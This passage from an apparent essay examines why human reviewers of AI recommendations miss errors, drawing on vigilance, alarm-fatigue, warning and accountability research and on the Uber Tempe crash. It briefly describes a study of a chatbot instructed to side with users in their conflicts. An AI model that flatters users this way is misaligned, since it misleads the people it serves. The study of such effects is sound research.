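These failures undermine the claim that an officer who has just forced herself through a dull meeting has less System 2 left for the bakery's file. They are less of a problem for Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973), which argues that mental capacity is limited at any one moment. On that account, she can't check the bakery's cash flow properly while she answers emails, but her capacity needn't shrink over the day. Dual-process theory depends only on this weaker claim.

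The vigilance decrement doesn't depend on ego depletion either. Helton and Russell (2015) object that critics of the resource theory conflate it with ego depletion. The theory concerns specific resources for executive processing, while ego depletion concerns general willpower. An officer's attention may therefore decline during a long session even if exercising self-control beforehand doesn't affect it.

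### From radar screens to loan files

Unlike a radar operator, a loan officer decides when to open the next file and has to act on each one. People perform better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, according to Hemmerich and colleagues. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched complicated displays for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they still missed signals.

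Hemmerich and colleagues cite research on mammogram reading that found no decline over time in readers' ability to tell cancers from normal scans, perhaps because missing a cancer matters far more than missing a double jump of a clock hand in a laboratory test. Hancock argues that the usual decline in vigilance results from making people keep watch in a laboratory. But studies of automated driving and military monitoring have found similar declines in realistic settings, so the laboratory setting isn't the only cause.

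The half-hour figure shouldn't become a rule about how long officers can review files. The laboratory results apply best to an officer who clicks "accept" on a long stream of recommendations that almost never need correcting, and less well to one who has to work through the accounts and write a decision.

### The rarer the error, the more often people miss it

Even a well-rested reviewer has trouble spotting rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

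Baddeley and Colquhoun found a similar pattern in 1969, when they varied the share of displays with a target from 2 to 36 percent. Klein and Feltmate report that people detected a smaller share of the targets when targets were rare but also made fewer false alarms, which points to a higher criterion. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that people become more cautious as they learn how rare the signals are, which is a sensible response. Craig's analysis of 30 studies supports this, since people tended to report too many signals at first and then adjusted.

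This has an awkward consequence for a bank that improves its scoring system. Suppose that a missed error costs six times as much as a false rejection, and that an officer with a d′ of 1.5 always uses the best cut-off from the earlier formula:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Best cut-off (k*) | AI errors in 1,000 files | Errors she catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 200 | about 169 (85%) | about 31 |
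| 5% | 1.5 | 50 | about 25 (49%) | about 25 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 10 | about 1 (13%) | about 9 |

When the share of wrong advice falls from 20 to 1 percent, the AI makes 95 percent fewer errors, but only about 70 percent fewer get past the officer. The bank is still better off with the more accurate system, but it should expect her to catch a smaller share of the errors. She catches a smaller share because, given the costs, she's right to reject almost nothing, not because she has become lazier or less able.

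The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers are likely to fix the obvious ones first. If her d′ drops to 1 when 1 percent of the advice is wrong, she catches only about 1 percent of the errors at the best cut-off. She also gets less practice as errors become rarer. At 40 files a day, she encounters two errors a day if the system is wrong on 5 percent of files, but only one a week if it is wrong on 0.5 percent.

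High alert is also a worse trade-off when errors are this rare. With a d′ of 1.5 and a cut-off of 0.5, she would catch about 8 of the 10 errors but reject about 305 correct recommendations.

### When is rare checking complacent?

Automation researchers call it "complacency" when operators trust a system so much that they stop monitoring it properly. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people missed many more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This happened when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but not when monitoring was their only job.

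The word "complacency" implies that the operator is at fault. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and Complacency* that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often she should have looked. Even an operator who looks as often as she should will miss some failures, because failures can occur between looks.

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, by Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, describes one attempt to set a standard for how often an operator needs to look, using the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from signal processing. To reconstruct a signal whose fastest component repeats f times a minute, you have to sample it more than 2f times a minute. If a dial takes at least a minute to swing up and back, an operator who looks slightly more often than every 30 seconds can follow it, even though she ignores it most of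 the time.

Unlike readings on a dial, loan recommendations don't vary smoothly from one to the next. If errors are isolated, the officer learns little about the next file by checking this one, so the earlier rule applies: check when p × d × B > c. Under that rule, the officer checks either all or none of the files that look alike. Checking a sample makes sense when errors persist, for example if a software update makes the scoring system read annual income as monthly income and nobody notices.

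A simple model gives the best sampling rate for such faults. Suppose that a fault begins on average once in 10,000 files (λ = 0.0001) and costs the bank L = $30 per file until somebody finds it. A check costs c = $15 and always reveals a fault. If the officer checks one file in every n, a fault lasts for about n/2 files on average, so the expected cost per file is roughly

c/n + λ × L × n/2

This is lowest when

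n* = √(2c / (λL)) = √(30 / 0.003) = 100

Checking one file in a hundred costs about 30 cents per file, including losses from faults the reviewer hasn't found yet. Checking every file costs about $15 per file. If faults become four times rarer, the best interval between checks doubles to 200 files.

On these assumptions, an officer who accepts 99 recommendations in a row without checking them may be doing her job well. But how often she should check depends on how often faults begin. She usually doesn't know that rate, and if she stops checking altogether, she won't find out if it changes. Real checks can also miss a fault, which would justify checking more often.

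A system can also be reliable overall but unreliable on one kind of recommendation. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a form of base rate neglect, in which people judge the AI's evidence but forget how common the outcome was in the first place. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants would default, and a system flags 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest. It recommends declining 45 + 95 = 140 applicants. The system is right about 90 percent of all applicants, but 68 percent of its declines are wrong, compared with 0.6 percent of its approvals. A loan officer who has heard that the system is "90 percent accurate" and seldom checks its declines is making a serious mistake.

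### More output than anyone can read

Sometimes a reviewer doesn't have enough time to give every file full attention. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 40 files keep an officer busy for almost seven hours. If the AI works so quickly that the bank sends her 120 files a day, she would need 20 hours. When the bank orders her to check them all anyway, she has to choose which ones to skip, and the bank could have made that choice more carefully.

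Time pressure makes decisions worse, but not always by making people defer more to AI. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit reduced accuracy without making people follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The rate of automation bias, meaning that an expert gave up a correct estimate after wrong advice, was 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the consequences worse.

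Long output can discourage people from reading even when they have plenty of time. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and runs programs. The agent had to find a particular spreadsheet and copy data from it, and the engineers had no time limit.

At the start, all four read the request closely, and three checked the files in the folder. Once the agent began producing pages of text, two looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the program contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

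The study covered four people from one company and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is. It also compares different stages of a task, so the drop in engagement may not be a vigilance decrement. The engineers checked whether the spreadsheet came out right, and the one who refused to read everything noticed inconsistencies in the result and had the agent correct them. Checking the result takes less work than reading the program and catches many errors, but it wouldn't reveal code that works on this spreadsheet and fails on the next, or code that does something harmful in the background.

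### Alarms and reminders

If people can't keep watch by themselves, software could alert them when they need to pay attention. Hospital monitors already do this, and they can do it too often. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Many made no sound, but there were 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers found that 89 percent of the heart-rhythm alarms they examined were false.

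Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how staff responded. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video recordings at a children's hospital to measure response times, and found that nurses took longer to respond when they had recently had more alarms that needed no action. Busy periods may explain part of this, since a nurse with many alarms probably also has more to do. Still, if nine alarms in ten are false and the nurse can't tell from the sound which one is real, it's reasonable to finish the current job before answering the next alarm.

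Reminders in partly automated cars have a better record. These cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. They set off 3,858 attention warnings and usually responded within about three seconds, before the warnings escalated. The institute concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing drivers' behaviour.

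However, drivers usually responded by nudging the steering wheel, which a person can do while looking at a phone. The institute therefore also called for better safeguards to make sure that drivers who respond are paying attention. That year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot that had covered hundreds of crashes. It judged that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving they could leave to the car. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, but the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough, partly because cars with the update had crashed.

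These reminders have an advantage over a banner that tells loan officers to stay alert. The car sounds a warning when it detects too little wheel movement or, in some models, when a camera detects the driver looking away, so the warning is somewhat connected to an actual lapse. A banner above every file appears whether or not the officer is reading, and she can dismiss it without opening the bakery's accounts.

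## How warnings, pressure and orders to slow down bias decisions

An officer who can't stay on high alert all day might still manage it for one important file. Suppose the bakery's application appears under a banner warning that the scoring system makes mistakes. Her manager has told her to take her time and reminded her that she'll have to answer for the result. She is well rested and has nothing else to do. One would expect her to judge this recommendation better than usual.

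Researchers have no agreed way to produce or measure "extreme attention". The evidence comes from experiments on related interventions, such as warnings, instructions to slow down, demands that people justify their decisions, and threats. Most of these are milder than what a worried manager could impose. They also work in different ways, so evidence that one backfires doesn't show that the others will.

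### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

A blanket warning is the same on every file, so it gives the officer no information about the bakery. It may convince her that wrong recommendations are more common than she thought, which would be a reason to lower her criterion and reject more recommendations, both right and wrong. It can improve her discrimination between right and wrong recommendations only if it gets her to open the accounts and they contain something that exposes the error.

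Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning of this kind on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and counted by eye the chickpeas or jellybeans in two sets of photographs of jars. They gave an answer, read a chatbot's advice, which was good about half the time, and then answered again. For a quarter of them, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

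| Task and condition | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no reminder | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Logic, reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Jars, no reminder | 80% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Jars, reminder | 74% | 53% | 0.6 |

These figures cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved more than halfway towards the advice.

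On the logic questions, the reminder reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, which is what the bank wants. On the jellybean jars, people seem to have followed slightly less of both the good and the bad advice without getting better at telling them apart, though neither change was significant. One possible explanation is that people can check a logical argument by rereading it, but they can't check a jellybean estimate by counting because some of the beans are hidden.

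If a warning had the same effect at the bank as it did on the jars, and 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, officers would catch about 4 more errors but reject about 57 more correct recommendations. Extra rejections can easily do harm. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested different ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. People overrode the AI on 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was right. A warning that produced more overrides of the same quality would lower accuracy.

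The result on the logic questions is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. It comes from two questions, its p-value of 0.04 is one of many that Bo and colleagues calculated, and people's final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Everyone had also answered before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing step, and people saw the reminder at most four times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder's effect may wear off with longer use.

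In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong recommendations, and the text made no significant difference to this rate. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

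Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse during the session. Asking people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a notice from TRR 318, the German research centre where they did the work.

Warnings have had better results when combined with teaching. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less inclined to ask it risky questions but did not change their plans to ask low-risk ones.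 This result concerns what people intended to do, not whether they could spot a wrong answer.

### More checking, same decisions

A warning can also lead reviewers to look at more information without improving their decisions. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), each person chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using software that misjudged three applicants per job. On the first job, people who had read a warning about errors opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. But they chose no better, picking an average of 4.39 suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second.

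The control group already scored close to the maximum of five, so the task left little room for improvement. Yet the people who had read the warning rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the control group. If a bank asked its officers whether a warning had helped, they might therefore say yes even if their decisions had not improved.

Page counts would also mislead the bank about whether more checking improves choices. Across all the participants, those who opened more pages chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49, but this may be because careful people both open more pages and choose better. If so, getting everyone to open more pages won't make them more careful.

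In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these warnings didn't reliably make people less sure they were in the right, or more willing to make amends.

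Ibrahim and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence. The two explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than some of the effects on trust. The margins of error also include 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, so a small benefit is still possible. But a warning might be least useful when, as here, the AI agrees with what the person already thinks.

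A disclaimer may even reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took disclaimers on AI-generated information as signs of honesty, and one became more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Participants rated banners at the top of AI content the least influential, at 3.11 on average. However, people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 on average, so the ratings can't be a very good measure of what disclaimers do.

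*Check the box!* describes an older study of automation bias. Participants who learned what the bias was and were encouraged to verify the system did better than both the control group and people who were only prompted to verify. Knowing how people go wrong gives an officer at least some idea of what to do differently.

### Orders to slow down

Medical researchers have tested instructions to slow down more thoroughly than anyone else, though without an AI. When Geoffrey Norman and colleagues encouraged residents (doctors in training) to slow down, the residents spent more time on cases but their accuracy didn't change. Sandra Monteiro and colleagues found that emergency physicians and residents did no better in slow conditions without interruptions. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes these trials and concludes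 that slowing down hasn't yet proved effective. It also reports that Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues trained medical students in cognitive forcing strategies and found no reduction in errors.

Giving doctors a checklist did not improve their accuracy in one study, even though it gave them something more specific to do than a general order to slow down. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist built on the word SLOW, with prompts to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. Volunteers, nearly all of them doctors, worked through ten online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Those who had to complete the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for the others.

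O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted about 168 participants to detect a gain of one case in ten. They recruited 300, but most gave up early or answered carelessly, which left 76. Even with this small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.94 cases to a gain of 0.45, so it excludes a gain of one case, provided that the dropouts didn't distort the comparison.

But the trial may not have tested slow thinking. People with the checklist took 1,472 seconds on average and the others took 1,359, a difference that could be due to chance. A visible timer also counted upwards to create a sense of urgency. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people clicked through the checklist just to reach the next case.

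In separate sessions, doctors who used the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. They rarely changed their answers, although they sometimes made safer plans for the patient. As in the hiring experiment, people who felt they had thought carefully hadn't necessarily decided better.

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) compared how long 117 residents took to make correct and incorrect diagnoses. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones 129. They compared each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's mistakes, so the difference can't be explained by better doctors being faster. That might explain why earlier studies found that faster doctors were at least as accurate as slower ones.

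The residents chose how long to take, so the results don't show that hurrying makes people more accurate. They probably answered easy cases quickly and correctly, but took longer and made more mistakes on hard ones.

Residents were about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale when they were right than when they were wrong, so their doubts were some guide to which cases deserved another look. They didn't use this guide very well. They wanted to consult further resources for 68 percent of their incorrect diagnoses and 59 percent of their correct ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

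### When does extra thinking help?

Some trials have found that slower, more structured thinking helps. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues found that conscious deliberation improved residents' accuracy on complex cases, though it worsened medical students' accuracy. In another of their studies, reflection counteracted availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because a similar case comes easily to mind. After Jenkins and colleagues trained mental health professionals to recognise and correct for thinking errors, the professionals made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children.

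Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may help only people who already know enough. This fits the earlier point about r, the chance of following bad advice after stopping to think. A resident who reconsiders a complex case knows other diagnoses to consider. A student may talk herself out of a correct guess without having a good alternative.

But knowledge can't be the whole explanation. *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) cites a randomised trial in which analytic reasoning improved medical students' diagnoses, and another study in which checklists helped physicians of every level find and fix mistakes. But Hartigan and colleagues cite a tool that was meant to help people spot their own biases while reading heart traces, and it had no overall effect on errors. Perhaps people find it easier to look for something on the trace than for a bias in their own thinking.

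Walayat and colleagues' own study shows how rarely busy people use such tools. They asked residents on a hospital ward to complete a structured review for any patient who still had no clear diagnosis after 24 hours. Each review took about 20 minutes, and residents completed them for only seven patients in three months, often citing lack of time. These patients' diagnoses changed about as often as those of 25 patients from the previous three months, but seven patients are too few to show whether the tool works.

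Most of these trials found that slowing down wasted time without doing harm, though Mamede's students made worse diagnoses. This evidence doesn't support the claim that orders to slow down backfire, in the sense of making decisions worse. But the bank has to pay for the extra time, so it would need some reason to expect better decisions.

### Having to justify the decision

A manager could instead make the officer answer for her decision. The best evidence that this helps comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied people working with fallible automated aids. Automation bias was less common among people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* links the reduction in bias to deeper thinking and more checking of the system's recommendations.

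Accountability improves thinking only under some conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they'll have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached the decision than about its outcome.

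People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their judgments towards it. Suppose the loan officer knows that her manager hates defaults. She'll find a refusal easier to defend than an approval, so she may need much less suspicion to reject an AI recommendation to approve than one to decline. She'll catch more wrong approvals but miss more wrong refusals. The manager will see fewer defaults and conclude that accountability works, because nobody finds out which refused applicants would have repaid.

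If the manager asks for reasons only after the reviewer has committed to a decision, the reviewer is likely to spend her effort defending it. This is the rationalisation described in the three-stage model, and it comes too late to improve the decision.

Accountability can even make people consider too much information. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people predicted students' grades from useful information mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details weakened people's predictions, especially when they expected to justify their answers. Similarly, an officer who expects questions about everything in the bakery's file may give weight to a misspelt street name to avoid having to explain why she ignored it.

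Kupfer and colleagues also tested the effect of making people feel responsible in their hiring experiment. They told one group that European data protection law obliged them to verify the software's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. These people felt more responsible than the control group (3.50 versus 2.64 out of 5), but they didn't check significantly more or make better choices.

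The paper suggests that holding people responsible may help when they answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. This doesn't fully fit the experiment, since the group expected questions about their reasoning. A more convincing suggestion in the paper is that the control group may also have felt accountable, because participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated. An officer whose bonus depends on her decisions might react more strongly, which could make those decisions better or worse.

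She might overrule the system to show that she is doing her job. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes many studies in which people working with an accurate AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The article proposes that people responsible for a decision feel a strong need to contribute to it, and that rubber-stamping feels wrong to them even when it would give the best results. The pattern is well supported, but this is one of several explanations the article offers, and people may simply underestimate the AI.

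Paying people for accuracy is another way to raise the stakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions, say "I don't know" or use advice from an AI that was usually wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, small payments for accuracy raised the share of right answers among people with the AI from 9 to 16 percent, and the share of "I don't know" responses from 3 to 8 percent. People without the AI still did much better, answering correctly 27 percent of the time and saying "I don't know" 44 percent of the time.

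### Stress and hypervigilance

Threats might have more effect than small rewards, but they also cause stress. In *Decision Making* (1977), Janis and Mann distinguished vigilance from hypervigilance, which in its extreme form is panic. A vigilant person sees serious risks in every option but believes that a good solution exists and that there is time to find it, so she searches carefully and weighs what she finds. A hypervigilant person also hopes for a good solution but believes that time is running out, so she searches frantically, jumps between options and seizes on whatever promises quick relief.

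A polite banner is unlikely to cause hypervigilance, but a threat of dismissal for the next missed error might, if the bank also sends the officer 120 files a day. She'd have a strong reason to search for mistakes and no time to do it properly. Hypervigilance could increase either overreliance or underreliance, because the choice that offered her quicker relief would depend on whether her manager punished following the AI's recommendations or rejecting them.

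Giora Keinan tested part of this idea in *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), in which 101 students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer, some under threat of electric shocks. Those under threat more often answered before looking at all the options, and they looked through the options less systematically. They had no time limit, so the threat alone made them rush. An officer in the same state might decide on the bakery before reaching the page with the second shop.

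A fast, selective search is sometimes better than a thorough one. In *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (1997), Johnston, Driskell and Salas gave navy personnel a simulated task of identifying ships and aircraft. They trained some to search selectively and decide quickly, and others to work systematically through all the information. The first group did better. However, they had learned the quick style as a method and hadn't fallen into it out of fear, so the result doesn't show that frightening people helps.

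### Experts who watch themselves

The pressure of high stakes can also make experts perform worse than their skill would predict, which psychologists call choking. One explanation is that pressure makes them focus on steps they normally do automatically.

Beilock and Carr (2001) tested this explanation with golf putting in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance*. Experienced golfers remembered less about individual putts than novices did, which suggests that they weren't paying much attention to the steps. In another experiment, people who had practised putting in the ordinary way got worse under pressure, but those who had got used to being self-conscious by practising in front of a video camera did not.

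In a later study by Beilock and colleagues that manipulated attention directly, experienced golfers putted less accurately when they had to monitor their own swing than when they had to listen for a tone. This is probably the clearest case of more attention making people perform worse. It might extend to the loan officer who can see in thirty seconds that a recommendation is wrong. If the bank made her monitor every step of her reasoning, it might disrupt a judgment that normally works.

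The comparison is weak, though. A putt is a single movement that takes about a second, and attending to one part of it can disrupt the rest. A loan review has stages, so the officer can form a quick impression first and examine it afterwards. She also has to compare figures and follow arguments, which an expert golfer doesn't do while putting.

Mental arithmetic is closer to her work, and *When High-Powered People Fail* (Beilock and Carr, 2005) found a different problem there. Under pressure, people with a large working memory lost their usual advantage on the hardest problems, probably because worries took up the working memory they needed for the calculation. System 2 depends on working memory, so a threat meant to make the officer think harder could leave her with less capacity to think. In signal detection terms, she would lose discrimination, whereas a blanket warning mainly risks shifting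 her criterion.

### The inverted U

People often sum up such findings with the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. If the law held for reviewers, it would seem to prove that extreme attention backfires, because any reviewer the bank pushed far enough would perform worse.

The original finding was much narrower. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson taught mice to choose a white box over a black one by shocking them when they entered the black one. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but a medium shock worked best when the difference was harder to see. Yerkes and Dodson tested only a few mice at each shock level, and they measured how quickly the mice learned, not their arousal or how well they used a skill they already had. Later psychologists reinterpreted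 the result as a general law about arousal and performance.

Research on very large rewards comes closer to testing the upper end of the curve. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues paid villagers in India to play games that required memory, creativity or motor skill. Those offered the largest reward, enough to cover months of ordinary spending, did worst. But those offered a medium reward did about as well as those offered a small one, so performance didn't rise before it fell. In another experiment, American students offered a large reward did better at pressing keys quickly but worse at adding numbers.

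These results support the idea that extreme pressure can harm thinking, but they don't show where the harm begins. The rewards were worth months of income, and no bank offers its officers that much for judging one file. Attention also differs from arousal. An officer can study the bakery's accounts closely while calm, or be so anxious that she reads the same line three times.

The inverted U can also fit any result unless someone measures arousal separately and says beforehand where the peak is. It can explain an improvement after a threat by placing officers below the peak, and a decline by placing them past it. A bank could test the working-memory explanation, which predicts that pressure does most damage on files where the officer has to keep several figures in mind at once, and little on files where the error is obvious.

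## Who is blamed when a person must watch everything

Ordering an officer to watch every recommendation may do little for her accuracy, but it can shift blame for the scoring system's mistakes from the people who designed and bought it to the officer who was supposed to catch them. At the same time, she may come to feel that the decision belongs to the system and not to her. She might check the bakery's refusal carelessly because it doesn't feel like her decision, while her employer still holds her responsible for it.

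### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Here the person protects the technology, by taking blame that would otherwise damage its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made things worse, but the designers had given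 them a misleading display, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew was clogging.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen showed that the dose hadn't been delivered when it had, so technicians gave it again. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also could detect the malfunction only through patients' reports of pain.

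If Elish is right, the reviewer most exposed to blame is one who could in principle have caught the error, however unlikely that was in practice. This describes almost any loan officer with the file open. But Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often operators take more than their share of the blame. Elish also examined public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

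### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, explained the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

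The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the car discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, the system still didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if braking could prevent a crash, and by then braking could only have made the crash less severe.

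Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. Vasquez's lapse went beyond an ordinary vigilance decrement because she had stopped watching the road.

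Uber had several chances to make her attention matter less:

- It disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.
- About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one.
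- It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Vasquez had also completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB notes that operators are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and that research consistently finds that "humans are very poor at this task".

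Even so, the agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the operator's and the car's mistakes "symptoms of a deeper problem" at Uber.

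The criminal case was much narrower. In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed it for Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

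The case is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, although Elish used it as one before the NTSB published its final report. Vasquez had a clear view and working brakes, and she broke a rule she knew. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and some of the blame placed on her was fair. But Uber had built a system that depended on constant attention, and it had 18 recent examples of operators who weren't giving it. Prosecuting only the operator ignores Uber's decision to rely on that attention. Other companies may also conclude that they can demand an unrealistic level of attention and leave the employee to face the charges if it lapses.

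### How outsiders divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people go easier on the machine. They had people read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. But when a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in Tempe, people blamed the machine less.

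Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient on faulty automation and that governments should set safety standards directly. Their short written scenarios give only limited support for these conclusions, because real jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue with one another. The results do suggest that people initially blame the machine less when there is also a person to blame.

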